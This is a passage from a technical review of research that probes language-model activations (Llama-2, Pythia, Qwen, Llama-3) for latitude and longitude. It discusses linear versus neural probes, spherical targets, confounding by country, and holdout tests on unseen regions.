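Outside researchers can test the geographical knowledge of closed models such as GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro only through their answers, because the developers do not provide activations. In the matching task from *GPSBench*, larger models were more accurate within some families. Accuracy on countries rose from 59.4% for Qwen3-8B to 86.5% for Qwen3-235B, although neither model got more than 3% of cities right. Newer models did not always do better. GPT-5.1 scored 12.9% on cities, compared with 16.8% for GPT-4.1. Without the activations, researchers cannot tell whether GPT-5.1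 represents these locations less precisely or is just worse at this task.

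## Fitting the probe: its form and the shape of the globe

After saving the activations, the researcher must choose what kind of regression to fit and how to express the locations it predicts. For place names in Llama-2, replacing the linear probe with a neural network changes the score only slightly. Latitude and longitude are awkward targets because distances in degrees do not match distances on the globe.

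### Linear probes and neural networks

Gurnee and Tegmark compared their ridge probes with a small neural network:

$$\hat{y} = W_2\,\text{ReLU}(W_1 a + b_1) + b_2$$

The network computes 256 weighted sums of the activation $a$, sets the negative ones to zero (the ReLU function) and combines the results into a latitude and a longitude. For Llama-2-70B, it has about 2.1 million weights, against 16,384 for the linear probe. These are the scores at 60% depth:

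| R² (linear / neural network) | World | USA | New York City |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0.881 / 0.897 | 0.799 / 0.819 | 0.219 / 0.204 |
| Llama-2-13B | 0.896 / 0.916 | 0.825 / 0.824 | 0.237 / 0.230 |
| Llama-2-70B | 0.911 / 0.926 | 0.864 / 0.869 | 0.359 / 0.312 |

For the World list, the rise from 0.911 to 0.926 lowers the typical error by 9% and is as large as the gain from replacing the 13B model with the 70B model. Gurnee and Tegmark call the improvements minimal, which is a little too dismissive for this list.

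On New York, the network does worse than the linear probe for all three models. A ReLU network can reproduce any linear probe, since $\text{ReLU}(t) - \text{ReLU}(-t) = t$, so it probably does worse because it overfits. Overfitting is more likely here because the New York list is half the size of the World list and its names are less informative about location.

The comparison is good evidence that location is linearly decodable, meaning that a fixed weighted sum of the activations recovers most of what a more flexible probe can find. It doesn't show that the model has a direction for latitude. If each country had its own perpendicular direction in the activations, a linear probe could recover the country's telephone code just as well as its average latitude.

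Other studies found larger gains from nonlinear probes. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, neural networks consistently beat linear probes on DeBERTa-v2 and GPT-Neo, and the gain was larger on GPT-Neo. Their linear probe had no ridge penalty, which may have made it a weak baseline. Chu and colleagues probed with neural networks, so we cannot tell from their errors whether the coordinates were linearly decodable.

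The sharpest contrast comes from *Can LLMs Learn to Map the World from Local Descriptions?*, whose main experiments used Qwen2.5-0.5B and an invented map, 100 km on each side, with 1,024 places. The model learned the map from statements of the distance and direction between pairs of places, and a later version also learned from descriptions of routes. The gap between the probes depended heavily on the target:

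| R² | Linear | Neural network |
|---|---|---|
| Position of a named place (east / north) | 0.97 / 0.99 | 1.00 / 1.00 |
| Current position along a route (east / north) | 0.68 / 0.69 | 0.99 / 0.99 |
| Distance between two places | 0.20 | 1.00 |

We can learn little from the last row about how the model stores places, because distance is not a linear function of coordinates. If one place is 30 km east of another, their eastward difference is +30 or −30, depending on which comes first, but the distance is 30 km either way. A linear probe would fail to predict distance even if it received the exact coordinates of both places.

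The route result is more informative because a position on the map could be linearly decodable. The linear probe's mean error was 18.7 km, against 3.0 km for the network. The model has to calculate this position from the start and the steps so far, whereas it can retrieve a named place's position from training. Perhaps calculated positions are less likely to be stored linearly.

For named places, the linear probe's mean error was 5.0 km, against 1.2 km for the network, but the comparison was probably unfair to the linear probe. Each Qwen2.5-0.5B activation has 896 numbers, and the probe had only about 920 training places. A regression without a penalty is very unstable when it has almost as many inputs as training places, because it can fit those places almost perfectly by using accidental patterns. A ridge penalty might have closed much of the gap.

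### The principal-component test

Linear probes also have enough weights to memorise accidental patterns. Gurnee and Tegmark therefore fitted probes to only the $k$ largest principal components of the activations. With $k = 10$, a probe has 20 weights for more than 31,000 training places, so it cannot memorise them one by one.

As $k$ increased, the rank correlation rose much faster than R². Gurnee and Tegmark take this as further evidence that the model represents location explicitly. In their view, location accounts for enough of the variation in the activations to appear in the top dozen components. They think the model orders places in its own coordinate system, and that the probe needs more components to convert that system into degrees. They conjecture that this system is a mesh of reference points at several scales, with each place represented as a mixture of the nearest points.

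Part of the gap between the rank correlation and R² is arithmetic. In an ordinary least-squares fit, R² equals the square of the correlation between the predictions and the truth, so a correlation of 0.7 corresponds to an R² of 0.49. The rank correlation is usually close to the ordinary correlation, so for small $k$ it would be well above R² even if the model's coordinates needed no conversion. Comparing R² with the *squared* rank correlation would remove most of this effect.

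The conversion would also have to correct uneven spacing, for example if a component ordered the countries correctly from west to east but spread Europe over half of its range. It can't be just a change of scale or a shift, because the regression refits both for every $k$.

A high rank correlation does not require much detail either. If the top components only sorted places into three equally large groups, from west to east, giving every place in a group the same prediction would produce a rank correlation of $\sqrt{1 - 1/9} \approx 0.94$. Barenholtz's results with 300 components suggest that the smaller components carry some of the finer detail. Dropping them barely changed Llama-2-7B's R², but the within-country correlation for latitude fell from 0.35 to 0.29.

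Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, offer another explanation. They assume that how often two place names occur near each other in text, relative to how common each name is, depends only on the distance between the places. They prove that, in an idealised setting with evenly spaced places, the principal components of word vectors learned from such text are waves across the map. The largest components are the longest waves, and the smaller ones are shorter waves that add finer detail.

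R² should therefore rise slowly as components are added. On a two-dimensional map, Karkada and colleagues' bound on the squared error with $k$ components shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{k}$, so halving the bound takes four times as many components. In the simpler case of places evenly spaced around a circle, the first pair of waves gives an R² of 0.61 for longitude, and ten pairs give 0.94.

Karkada and colleagues found similar slow waves across the 48 contiguous US states in word vectors, text embeddings and a language model. They tested the predicted fall in error on historical years, not on places. Their explanation is compatible with the model having its own coordinates, because a set of waves is a kind of coordinate system. But static word vectors show the same pattern, so finding it in Llama-2 is weak evidence of anything beyond word statistics.

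### Longitude and the date line

A place at 179° E and one at 179° W are 2° apart on the globe, but the regression receives their longitudes as 179 and −179, which differ by 358. If the activations for Suva in Fiji (178.4° E) and Apia in Samoa (171.8° W) are similar, a linear probe may give both cities a longitude somewhere between 178.4 and −171.8. The midpoint is 3.3° E, which at the latitude of Fiji or Samoa is in the South Atlantic, almost on the opposite side of the world. Few places lie close to the date line, so the effect on a worldwide R² is probably small, but it could badly distort a map of the Pacific.

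Degrees of longitude also vary in length. One degree is about 111 km at the equator and 56 km at 60° N, but the regression penalises a one-degree error equally at both latitudes.

Chen and colleagues dealt with both problems by training probes to minimise the distance along the Earth's surface. For two points with latitudes $\varphi_1, \varphi_2$ and longitudes $\lambda_1, \lambda_2$, on a sphere of radius $r$, this distance is

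$$d = 2r \arcsin\sqrt{\sin^2\frac{\varphi_2 - \varphi_1}{2} + \cos\varphi_1 \cos\varphi_2 \sin^2\frac{\lambda_2 - \lambda_1}{2}}$$

In Chen and colleagues' maps from GPT-Neo, Chinese and Japanese cities overlapped when the probe minimised squared errors in degrees, but separated when it minimised surface distance. They conclude that the model's activations reflect the geometry of the Earth. However, the surface distances are added up without being squared, so large errors have less influence on the fit. This could also explain the improvement, especially since China and Japan are far from the date line.

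Another remedy keeps the ordinary ridge regression and changes its targets. The researcher converts each latitude $\varphi$ and longitude $\lambda$ into a point on a sphere of radius 1:

$$x = \cos\varphi\cos\lambda, \qquad y = \cos\varphi\sin\lambda, \qquad z = \sin\varphi$$

The probe predicts all three numbers, and the researcher converts them back:

$$\hat{\varphi} = \text{atan2}\left(\hat{z}, \sqrt{\hat{x}^2 + \hat{y}^2}\right), \qquad \hat{\lambda} = \text{atan2}(\hat{y}, \hat{x})$$

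The function atan2 is an arctangent that uses the signs of both inputs to find the right quadrant. On the equator, 179° E becomes (−0.9998, 0.0175, 0) and 179° W becomes (−0.9998, −0.0175, 0). The two targets are now 0.035 Earth radii apart, or about 220 km, which matches the real distance between the two points.

Spherical targets may also need fewer components. In the circle example, R² rises slowly because the probe has to approximate the jump from 180 to −180 with smooth waves. The cosine and sine of longitude have no such jump. They are the first pair of waves, so two components recover them exactly. No study seems to have repeated the principal-component test with spherical targets.

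Related work suggests that the choice between a spherical and a flat method matters most near the poles and in areas with little training data. *Sphere2Vec* (Mai, Xuan and colleagues, 2023) does the reverse of decoding, turning coordinates into inputs for a neural network, mainly to help it classify images. Its spherical method did significantly better than flat ones in those places.

### A globe from Llama-3

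In the LessWrong post *There is a globe in your LLM*, jacob_drori (2024) fitted a probe with spherical targets to Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The inputs were place names from Gurnee and Tegmark's World dataset, without a prompt. The probe used activations at the last token, 70% of the way through the layers, and was tested on a random 20% of the places. The predicted and true locations were on average 535 miles (about 860 km) apart, measured in a straight line through the Earth.

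This score is better than it would be for all 40,000 places, because jacob_drori first asked the model which country each place was in and removed the roughly 7,000 places it answered incorrectly. Those places probably have the largest errors. If their mean error were 2,000 miles, including them would raise the overall mean to about 790 miles.

The straight-line measure may overstate the error, because a linear probe's predictions need not lie on the surface of the sphere. A point directly below the right city, 10% of the way to the Earth's centre, is about 400 miles off even though its latitude and longitude are correct. The post doesn't say whether the predictions were moved to the surface before the error was measured.

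jacob_drori asks whether models use a globe as well as a flat atlas, but successful decoding can't answer that. Llama-3's activations also gave a recognisable flat map. Because a globe and a flat map are not linear transformations of each other, the activations must contain enough different features for a linear probe to build either shape. Separate features for many countries would be enough. The post gives no comparable error for the flat map, so it also leaves open whether spherical targets improve accuracy.

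### Circular longitude in text embeddings

Feuerstein, Klimkowski and colleagues (2026), in *Recovering Temporal and Geographic Signals from Language Model Embeddings*, looked for circular longitude without fitting a regression. They used text embeddings, each of which is a single vector that a model outputs for a whole text. They made an axis by summing the differences between the vectors of places at opposite ends of a range, then ranked other places by how closely their vectors aligned with this axis.

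For longitude, they took the most-viewed populated places from Gurnee and Tegmark's World list and divided the globe into three arcs. They measured the order with Kendall's τ, which is the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order. With Google's text-embedding-004, the results were:

| Arc, going east | Kendall's τ | Pearson correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Manhattan to Budapest | 0.788 | 0.79 |
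| Budapest to Tokyo | 0.451 | 0.70 |
| Tokyo to Manhattan | 0.848 | 0.931 |

The arc from Tokyo to Manhattan, which crosses the date line, has the best order. Feuerstein and colleagues say only that the model "may be" capturing a circle. This caution is justified because each arc appears to have had its own axis, and three unrelated straight lines could produce the same scores. In a separate test on famous places around the world, a single straight axis reached a τ of 0.795 for longitude.

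The inputs also named the country, as in "Manhattan, United States". Sorting places into seven equal groups in the right order gives a τ of about 0.86, even with no order within the groups, so country names could account for much of the result. A stronger test would project all the places onto one plane and check whether they form a ring, with Fiji next to Samoa. Feuerstein and colleagues say they are working on a circular projection.

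### Leaks between training and test places

Any of these probes can score too well if the training data include near-copies of the test places. Gurnee and Tegmark grouped New York sites by complex and kept each creator's songs, films and books on the same side of the train-test split. They mention no such grouping for the World list.

Near-copies may help the neural network more than the linear probe, because the network has far more capacity to memorise. The network beat the linear probe by 0.015 to 0.020 on the World list, but never by more than 0.002 on the two grouped lists, New York and creative works. The lists differ in many other ways, so this is only weak evidence that leakage contributed to the gain.

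Information can also leak within the training data. When leave-one-out cross-validation drops one LaGuardia terminal to choose the ridge penalty, the other terminals stay in the data used for fitting. A weak penalty then looks better than it would for an unfamiliar airport. Leaving out a whole complex at a time avoids this. Computing principal components from the training places only, as Barenholtz did, avoids a similar leak.

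A training pair can reveal the answer to a test pair that lists the same two places in reverse order. *Can LLMs Learn to Map the World from Local Descriptions?* therefore kept the statements about A to B and B to A on the same side when splitting the language model's own training data. For the World list, a researcher could keep together places that lie within 20 km of each other or share a distinctive word in their names. The training set would still contain many other places from the same country as a test place.

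## Checking whether the probe reads position or only country

A probe can draw a good world map from activations whose only information about location is the country. Gurnee and Tegmark raised this problem themselves. They expect Llama-2 to have a nearly separate yes-or-no feature for each country, such as "is in Norway". A probe could then multiply each feature by its country's latitude and add the results. This would put every place at the centre of its country, and the layout of the countries would come from the researcher's coordinates.

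### A map from three countries

Suppose the activation for any place in Norway is the vector $u_N$, for any place in Italy $u_I$ and for any place in Kenya $u_K$, where the three vectors are perpendicular and have length 1. A probe with the weights

$$w = 65\,u_N + 43\,u_I - 1\,u_K$$

predicts 65° N for every Norwegian place, because $w \cdot u_N = 65$ and the other two terms vanish. With two towns per country, it gives these predictions:

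| | True latitude | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Tromsø | 70 | 65 |
| Oslo | 60 | 65 |
| Milan | 45 | 43 |
| Naples | 41 | 43 |
| Marsabit | 2 | −1 |
| Mombasa | −4 | −1 |

The squared errors add up to 76, and the squared distances from the mean latitude add up to 4,593. So R² is 0.98, even though the probe cannot distinguish Tromsø from Oslo.

The vectors for Norway, Italy and Kenya are at right angles to each other, so nothing in them places Italy between the other two. If the researcher moved Norway to the equator and Kenya to the Arctic in the probe's training data, a refitted probe would predict these false locations with the same R² of 0.98. Llama-2-7B's activations have 4,096 dimensions, enough for a separate direction for every country in the world.

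The usual control with shuffled labels does not detect whether a probe reads only the country. In *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, for example, the probes had an R² of about 0.43 to 0.68 with the real coordinates and nearly zero with shuffled ones. But shuffling coordinates between individual cities might give Oslo a latitude from Kenya and Tromsø one from Italy. This breaks the link between country and latitude, so a probe that read only the country would fail too. Exchanging coordinates between whole countries would be more informative, because such a probe would do as well with the exchanged coordinates as with the real ones.

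### A predictor that knows only the country

Barenholtz tested how well country alone predicts coordinates on the World list. His country-mean predictor receives the true country of each test place and predicts the average coordinates of that country's training places. It scores an R² of 0.96 for latitude and 0.97 for longitude, while the probe on Llama-2-7B scores 0.88 for both.

The predictor does so well because most of the variation in the list is between countries, with only about 4% of the variance in latitude and 3% in longitude within them. If the latitudes have a standard deviation of 25 degrees, the predictor's typical error is still about 5 degrees, or 550 km, which is large within a country like Italy, though small on a world map.

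The predictor is given a label that places a village in France, whereas Llama-2-7B has to infer the country from the village's name, so the comparison doesn't show that the model encodes less geographic information than the predictor has. It does show that a probe that reads only countries could reach an R² of 0.88, so the score alone isn't evidence that the probe reads anything more specific.

The within-country correlation is a more direct test, because the country-mean predictor scores 0 on it by construction. Barenholtz's results are in the third column below, as latitude / longitude:

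| | R² | Within-country correlation | Correlation expected from noisy positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe, averaged over the name | 0.47 / 0.53 | 0.06 / 0.05 | 0.19 / 0.18 |
| Llama-2-7B, layer 0 | 0.49 / 0.56 | 0.10 / 0.05 | 0.19 / 0.19 |
| Pythia-2.8B, layer 24 | 0.76 / 0.79 | 0.20 / 0.12 | 0.34 / 0.32 |
| Llama-2-7B, layer 24 | 0.88 / 0.88 | 0.35 / 0.23 | 0.48 / 0.42 |

A correlation of 0.35 looks poor, but even a probe that read true positions would have a low correlation here if it read them with some error. The last column is a rough calculation of how low. Suppose each prediction is proportional to the true coordinate plus a random error that is unrelated to the country. If the coordinate has a total variance of 1 and the error a variance of $\sigma^2$, then $R^2 = 1/(1+\sigma^2)$, which gives $\sigma^2 = (1-R^2)/R^2$. Within countries, the true variance is only $v = 0.04$ for latitude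 or 0.03 for longitude, while the error is as large as before. The expected correlation is therefore

$$r = \sqrt{\frac{v}{v + (1-R^2)/R^2}}$$

For Llama-2-7B at layer 24, this gives expected correlations of 0.48 for latitude and 0.42 for longitude. The measured values, 0.35 and 0.23, are below these but well above the 0 expected if the probe read only country. The calculation is only a guide, because the expected correlations would be higher if places in the same country tended to share the same error, for example if the probe put all of Portugal too far east. The measured values would then fall further short.

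### What depth and the stronger model add

Between layer 0 and layer 24, Llama-2-7B's R² for latitude rises by 0.39. Since only 4% of the variance lies within countries, better ordering inside them can account for at most 0.04 of that rise. The rest must come from putting places in or near the right country. The same limit applies to Llama-2-7B's lead of 0.12 over Pythia-2.8B. These figures support Barenholtz's conclusion that both gains are mostly coarse sorting.

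The probe also recovers some of the ordering of places within countries. The within-country correlation for latitude rises from 0.10 to 0.35 with layer depth, and Llama-2-7B's lead over Pythia-2.8B and GloVe on this measure is larger than chance would explain.

The pattern is similar within continents, where Barenholtz subtracted continental averages instead of national ones. Llama-2-7B's correlation is 0.80 for latitude and 0.50 for longitude, compared with 0.33 and 0.14 for GloVe. But a predictor that uses only each country's mean coordinates reaches 0.92 and 0.82, so these correlations don't show that the probe reads anything more than country.

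However, gains that are mostly at country scale could come from better information about either each place's country or its exact position. If a model encoded every place's position more precisely, the decoded positions would also move into the right countries, and R² would rise mostly for that reason. The within-country results are more useful for telling these two explanations apart.

Barenholtz pooled all countries, so large ones count for far more than small ones. A place in Russia can lie 60 degrees of longitude from the national average, while places in Belgium lie within about 2 degrees of the Belgian average. The 0.35 and 0.23 may therefore mostly reflect a few large countries. A probe could also order many American places just by recognising the state in the name.

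The probe fitted to the whole world also seems to fail to recover much of the within-country detail in the activations. When Gurnee and Tegmark fitted a separate probe to their USA list, Llama-2-7B reached an R² of 0.799, or a correlation of about 0.89. State names and ZIP codes make that list easier, but they are unlikely to explain the whole gap between 0.89 and the world probe's within-country correlation of 0.35.

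### Removing the country from the activations

Barenholtz tested this by taking the country information out. He fitted a regression that predicted each activation from the country label alone, subtracted its prediction from the activation, and fitted a new coordinate probe to what was left. With little or no penalty, this amounts to subtracting the average activation for France from every French place, the average for Kenya from every Kenyan place, and so on. The subtraction removed between a fifth and a quarter of the variance in the activations:

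| Latitude / longitude | R² | Within-country correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, full activations | 0.88 / 0.88 | 0.35 / 0.23 |
| Llama-2-7B, country removed | 0.01 / 0.00 | 0.55 / 0.53 |
| Pythia-2.8B, full activations | 0.76 / 0.79 | 0.20 / 0.12 |
| Pythia-2.8B, country removed | 0.01 / 0.00 | 0.47 / 0.49 |

The fall in R² from 0.88 to about 0.01 looks like proof that the probe had read only countries, but the fall would be almost as large for a model with a perfect representation of latitude. After the subtraction, the average activation is about the same for every country. A linear probe must then predict about the same average latitude for Norway as for Kenya, which puts 96% of the variance in latitude out of its reach. Even perfect ordering within countries would only bring R² to 0.04. With a within-country correlation of 0.55, the most it can reach is about

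$$0.55^2 \times 0.04 \approx 0.01$$

which is the value that Barenholtz found. The low R² is therefore no evidence for or against a map inside the model.

The rise in the within-country correlation is more informative. The original probe minimises squared error over the whole world, and nearly all of that error depends on getting countries right. Weights that separate France from Canada can therefore reduce the total error even if they scatter the French villages, because the scatter adds little error by comparison. Once the country averages are removed, only differences within countries remain to be fitted, so the new probe can use the directions that order villages from north to south.

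Another of Barenholtz's results shows how large the scatter is. He replaced each of Llama-2-7B's original predictions with the average prediction for that place's true country, which throws away all ordering within countries. R² for latitude *rose*, from 0.88 to 0.93. The within-country part of the error must therefore have fallen by 0.05, from 0.09 to 0.04. If the predictions have a standard deviation of $s$ within countries, where the true latitudes have $\sqrt{0.04} = 0.2$, then

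$$0.04 + s^2 - 2(0.35)(0.2)s = 0.09$$

which gives $s \approx 0.30$. The predictions for places in the same country are spread out about one and a half times as widely as the places themselves. Perhaps the activations for some villages in Brittany resemble those for Welsh villages, and the probe moves them towards Wales.

Correlations of 0.55 and 0.53 are good evidence that the activations hold more about location than the country, because otherwise subtracting the country would have left nothing to order places by. But the researcher uses the true country of each test place in the subtraction, which helps the new probe. The remaining information could also be something other than position. A feature for Brittany, for the Basque language or for the state of Iowa would remain after the subtraction and help order places within a country.

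Some of the ordering within countries comes from word associations. When Barenholtz also removed whatever static word vectors could predict beyond the country, Llama-2-7B's correlations fell to 0.46 and 0.39. Removing random directions with the same variance left them almost unchanged, at 0.54 and 0.52. Most of the ordering within countries is therefore not linearly predictable from the averaged word vectors for the place name, though a richer set of word associations might account for more of it.

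### Static vectors as a yardstick

Wikipedia2Vec's vectors for whole articles are one such richer set. Each vector is fitted to predict the words around links to its article and the other articles it is linked with. In Barenholtz's comparison, their R² of 0.79 is level with Pythia-2.8B's. Their within-country correlations of 0.25 and 0.11 are close to Pythia's 0.21 and 0.13, while Llama-2-7B has 0.36 and 0.24. The clearest difference from Llama-2-7B is still the median error, which is 2,448 km for the article vectors and 758 km for Llama-2-7B.

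The article vectors have an advantage because they come from the encyclopedia that supplied the list of places, and because each belongs to a known article, so it is clear which San Lorenzo a vector represents. Barenholtz therefore treats them as proof that fixed word associations can support this much decoding, but does not claim that Llama-2 works the same way.

To find which words carry the signal, he also measured how similar the GloVe vector of each of 15,923 common English words was to each place name's, and correlated the similarities with the places' coordinates. Names of eastern places were closer to British spellings such as "organising" and "centred", names of western places to "ucla" and "purdue", and names of southern places to words such as "dengue". These words indicate location indirectly, since British spelling distinguishes much of the Commonwealth from the United States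 and association with a tropical disease distinguishes Mozambique from Norway.

Country names also contribute to the probe's accuracy. Removing the directions that 68 country names span in the GloVe vectors lowered R² by 0.095 from 0.47 for latitude and by 0.091 from 0.53 for longitude. Removing directions for matched random words lowered it by 0.032 and 0.055, respectively. Most of the accuracy remained, so a place's country can be recognisable from many ordinary words without the country's name.

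### Geometry from word co-occurrence

Karkada and colleagues show how word associations could produce an internal map, although Barenholtz contrasts the two. If co-occurrence depends on distance, as they assume, word vectors have a map-like geometry before anyone fits a probe. In the three-country example, Norway's vector was perpendicular to Kenya's and would have been perpendicular to Sweden's too. Under Karkada and colleagues' assumption, it would be closer to Sweden's than to Kenya's, so the model would already contain some of the layout.

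Places need not appear in the same text to have similar vectors. Karkada and colleagues deleted all the statistics on how often months occur near each other, and the word vectors for the months still formed a circle in the right order. They attribute this to the many other words that depend on the season. "December" occurs near "ski" and "August" near "beach", which is enough to place both months in the year. They argue that the same holds for geography. Two Alpine villages that no text mentions together could still have similar vectors because both occur near "glacier" and "chalet".

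This is a serious alternative to both of the other explanations. Under it, the model can have a real, continuous geometry that comes from the simple word statistics Barenholtz uses as his baseline. It would also explain why static vectors and language models yield similar maps that differ mainly in precision.

The geographical evidence for it is still thin, because Karkada and colleagues tested only the 48 contiguous US states, each represented by one point. They didn't test cities around the world or positions within a state. For the theoretical prediction, they chose by eye how quickly co-occurrence falls with distance, and they judged the match from maps of the largest components. For the language model Gemma 2 2B, they left out the largest component because it mainly separated states with two-token names, such as West Virginia, from the others.

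National borders are the most obvious problem for the assumption. Strasbourg lies across the Rhine from the German town of Kehl and about 400 km from Paris, but English text presumably mentions it with Paris far more often than with Kehl. Karkada and colleagues expect the symmetry to hold only when no other feature strongly distinguishes the words, and nationality is probably such a feature. In their results for years, the two world wars left kinks in an otherwise smooth curve. If borders affect place names more strongly than the wars affected years, co-occurrence would group places by country, with some distance information between and within the groups. Barenholtz's within-country results would fit this pattern well.

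### A hierarchy of reference points

In the mesh that Gurnee and Tegmark conjecture, each place is a mixture of the nearest reference points at several scales. Dijon might be half Paris and half Lyon at the finest scale. A probe that multiplies each reference point by its latitude then predicts

$$0.5 \times 48.9 + 0.5 \times 45.8 \approx 47.3$$

which is Dijon's true latitude. The arithmetic is the same as in the three-country example, except that a place can now belong partly to several points. The model supplies the fact that Dijon is between Paris and Lyon, and the probe supplies the positions of Paris and Lyon.

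A hierarchy of yes-or-no features would look similar in most tests. The model could represent Dijon with one feature for Europe, one for France and one for Burgundy. The probe would then learn a latitude for each feature and put places in different regions of France in the right order. Gurnee and Tegmark acknowledge that withholding whole countries, their main check on whether the probe reads only country, does not rule this out. Both kinds of hierarchy predict strong sorting by country with weaker ordering inside it, as in Barenholtz's data. Tests near borders would distinguish them, because a mixture changes gradually there while a yes-or-no feature switches abruptly.

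Sparse autoencoders are one way to look for reference points. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) found that their features divide a continuous concept into overlapping local patches. For example, one feature might respond most to years around 1940 and gradually less to earlier and later ones, while neighbouring features cover the decades on either side. A mesh of reference points would look similar, but the paper's examples are years and weekdays rather than places, and the patches could come from the way autoencoders split up any smooth curve.

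*Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* plotted 3,552 cities with their countries and continents, using the Mistral-7B feature group that responds to all three. A shared group is compatible with a hierarchy. The plot would support the mesh in particular only if it showed that a city is a mixture of its nearest neighbours, which the study did not test.

### Countries and cities in written answers

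Models also identify countries more accurately than cities in written answers. In the matching task from *GPSBench*, models had to give the city for a pair of coordinates. Depending on the model, the city they gave was in the right country 59 to 97% of the time, in the right province 26 to 73% of the time, and correct 1 to 23% of the time. Across all models, 80.4% of the incorrect cities were in the right country.

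Like a high R², this result is consistent with both a model that knows only countries and a model with slightly blurred positions. An error of 50 km rarely changes the country but often changes the city. Many of the wrong answers are close, which is evidence for blurred positions or a fine hierarchy. For the coordinates of Emure-Ekiti in Nigeria, GPT-4.1 answered Akure, the state capital, which is about 35 km away. *GPSBench* reports that models commonly get the province right but replace a small town with a larger one nearby. Knowing only the country would not make Akure a more likely answer than Lagos.

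Moving the benchmark's coordinates by random distances of up to about 1 km also barely changed accuracy. The benchmark paper takes this as a sign that the models understand coordinates and have not memorised them as strings. But a shift of 1 km changes only the second decimal place or so, so a model that had learned that "7.4, 5.4" goes with Ondo State would also pass.

Questions about direction give a clearer sign of reasoning by country. Portland, Oregon, is further north than Toronto (45.5° N against 43.7° N), but when asked whether Toronto is northeast or northwest of Portland, models tended to assume that Toronto is further north because Canada is north of the United States. On questions designed to expose this bias, accuracy rose from 70% to 100% when the prompt included the coordinates, although the whole set has only 22 questions. A model that stored only countries would make this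 mistake, but so might one that stores both latitudes and uses the countries instead when it answers without working through the numbers.

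## Testing on regions the probe has never seen

A regional holdout keeps every place in one region out of the probe's training data. It can distinguish a model that encodes position from one that only has a separate feature for each country, which a random split can't do. If Llama-2 had only country features, a probe fitted without any Norwegian places would have no useful weight for the Norway feature, so it would put Tromsø and Oslo near the average of its training places. If the activations encoded position, the same probe could put both towns roughly where they belong.

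### Unseen countries, states and boroughs

Gurnee and Tegmark withheld one country at a time from the World list, one state from the USA list and one borough from the New York list. For France, for example, the procedure is:

1. Remove every French place from the training data.
2. Fit a new probe on the remaining places, using the same activations as before.
3. Predict the French places with this probe and average their proximity errors.
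4. For comparison, average the errors of the French test places under the random split, where the training data include other French places.

They then averaged both figures over all the regions in the list:

| Proximity error (random split → region withheld) | Countries | US states | New York boroughs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0.071 → 0.170 | 0.144 → 0.192 | 0.331 → 0.473 |
| Llama-2-13B | 0.068 → 0.156 | 0.144 → 0.189 | 0.319 → 0.470 |
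| Llama-2-70B | 0.071 → 0.164 | 0.121 → 0.188 | 0.262 → 0.433 |
| Share of the 70B model's advantage over 0.5 lost | 22% | 18% | 72% |

An error of 0.164 means that 16% of the predictions land closer to a place than its own prediction does. Europe has about 29% of the places that Barenholtz sorted by continent, so if France were typical, the number of predictions landing closer to a French town than its own would be more than half the number of places in Europe. For a withheld state, an error of 0.188 corresponds to the number of places in about nine average-sized states. The probe seems to find only the right general part of the map.

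Model size barely matters for unseen countries and states. From the 7B to the 70B model, the error for states falls by 16% under the random split but only by 2% when the state is withheld. For withheld countries, the 13B model does best. Perhaps larger models mainly make it easier to recognise which state a name belongs to, which would help only a probe that has been fitted to other places in that state.

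The 70B model's wider activations could also contribute, since they let the probe pick up more patterns that hold only in the training states. Gurnee and Tegmark didn't repeat the holdouts with the same number of probe inputs for each model. They also give no confidence intervals, so size may still have a modest benefit.

Withholding a region doesn't remove every shortcut. ZIP codes in Iowa begin with 5, as they do in Minnesota, Wisconsin, Montana and the Dakotas. A probe fitted without Iowa can still learn that ZIP codes starting with 5 belong in or near the upper Midwest. German-sounding names could also help a probe fitted without Austria place it near Germany. Both cues give reasonable predictions without any representation of latitude or longitude.

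### Chance is a weak comparison

Gurnee and Tegmark describe performance on withheld regions as "clearly better than random", where random means a proximity error of 0.5. But a probe with no information about a missing country would put that country's places near the middle of the training data, which is a much better guess than a random location.

We can estimate how much better by assuming that places are spread evenly over a round map of radius 1 and that the predictions for all the other places are accurate. For a place at distance $r$ from the centre, a prediction at the centre is off by $r$. The share of other predictions within that distance of the place is $r^2$ up to $r = 0.5$, and it rises to 0.39 at the edge of the map. Averaged over the whole map, the proximity error is about 0.29.

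The 0.164 for unseen countries is still better than this baseline, but by far less than it seems when compared with 0.5. The baseline for the real World list may be lower than 0.29. The list's average location is probably in or near North Africa, so guessing that point would score well for many countries in Africa and the Middle East, and the published average counts every country equally.

The baseline is higher for New York because the probe's other predictions also cluster near the middle of the city. A regression with an R² of 0.359 typically spreads its predictions only about 0.6 times as widely as the true locations. With that spread, the same calculation gives a proximity error of about 0.37 for always guessing the middle. The 70B model's error on withheld boroughs is 0.433, so its probe probably does worse than this guess, and the smaller models' errors are even higher.

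### Right direction, wrong distance

Gurnee and Tegmark also plotted the predictions for each withheld country and state, with the true locations and the average of the training data. They report that the probe gets a region's relative position right but not its absolute position. They measure relative position by the angle between the region's true and predicted centres.

Suppose the training places average 28° N, 14° E, and Japan's centre is at about 36° N, 138° E. A probe that put Japan at 32° N, 76° E, in northern India, would have the direction from the training average exactly right on a flat map, but only half the distance.

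They take the plots as weak evidence that the probe extracts features the model has learned but memorises how to convert the model's coordinates into human ones. They add that a hierarchy of yes-or-no features could also explain the results.

The second explanation seems at least as good. If the model had two internal coordinates that were a stretched, rotated or shifted copy of latitude and longitude, converting them to real latitude and longitude would take only six numbers. The other countries would be more than enough to determine these numbers, so the probe would place Japan correctly too. Errors in absolute position suggest that the relationship is more irregular, or that the probe relies on features that work only in some regions.

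Direction is also an easy test, because from a starting point in North Africa, all of East Asia lies roughly to the east and most of the Americas to the west. A probe that used an "in Asia" feature and the resemblance between Japanese and Korean places could get Japan's direction right without more detailed information about its location. The plots have no summary figures for the angles, so it is hard to tell how much more precise the directions are than those such a probe would give.

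### Unseen continents

Barenholtz set a harder test by withholding each of five continents in turn. He fitted a probe to the other four, predicted the missing one and calculated a single R² over the predictions for all five. For the language models, he used layer 19 throughout. The comparison is a random five-fold split of the same places:

| R² (latitude / longitude) | Random split | Continent withheld |
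|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0.89 / 0.89 | −0.22 / −0.64 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.75 / 0.79 | −0.31 / −0.74 |
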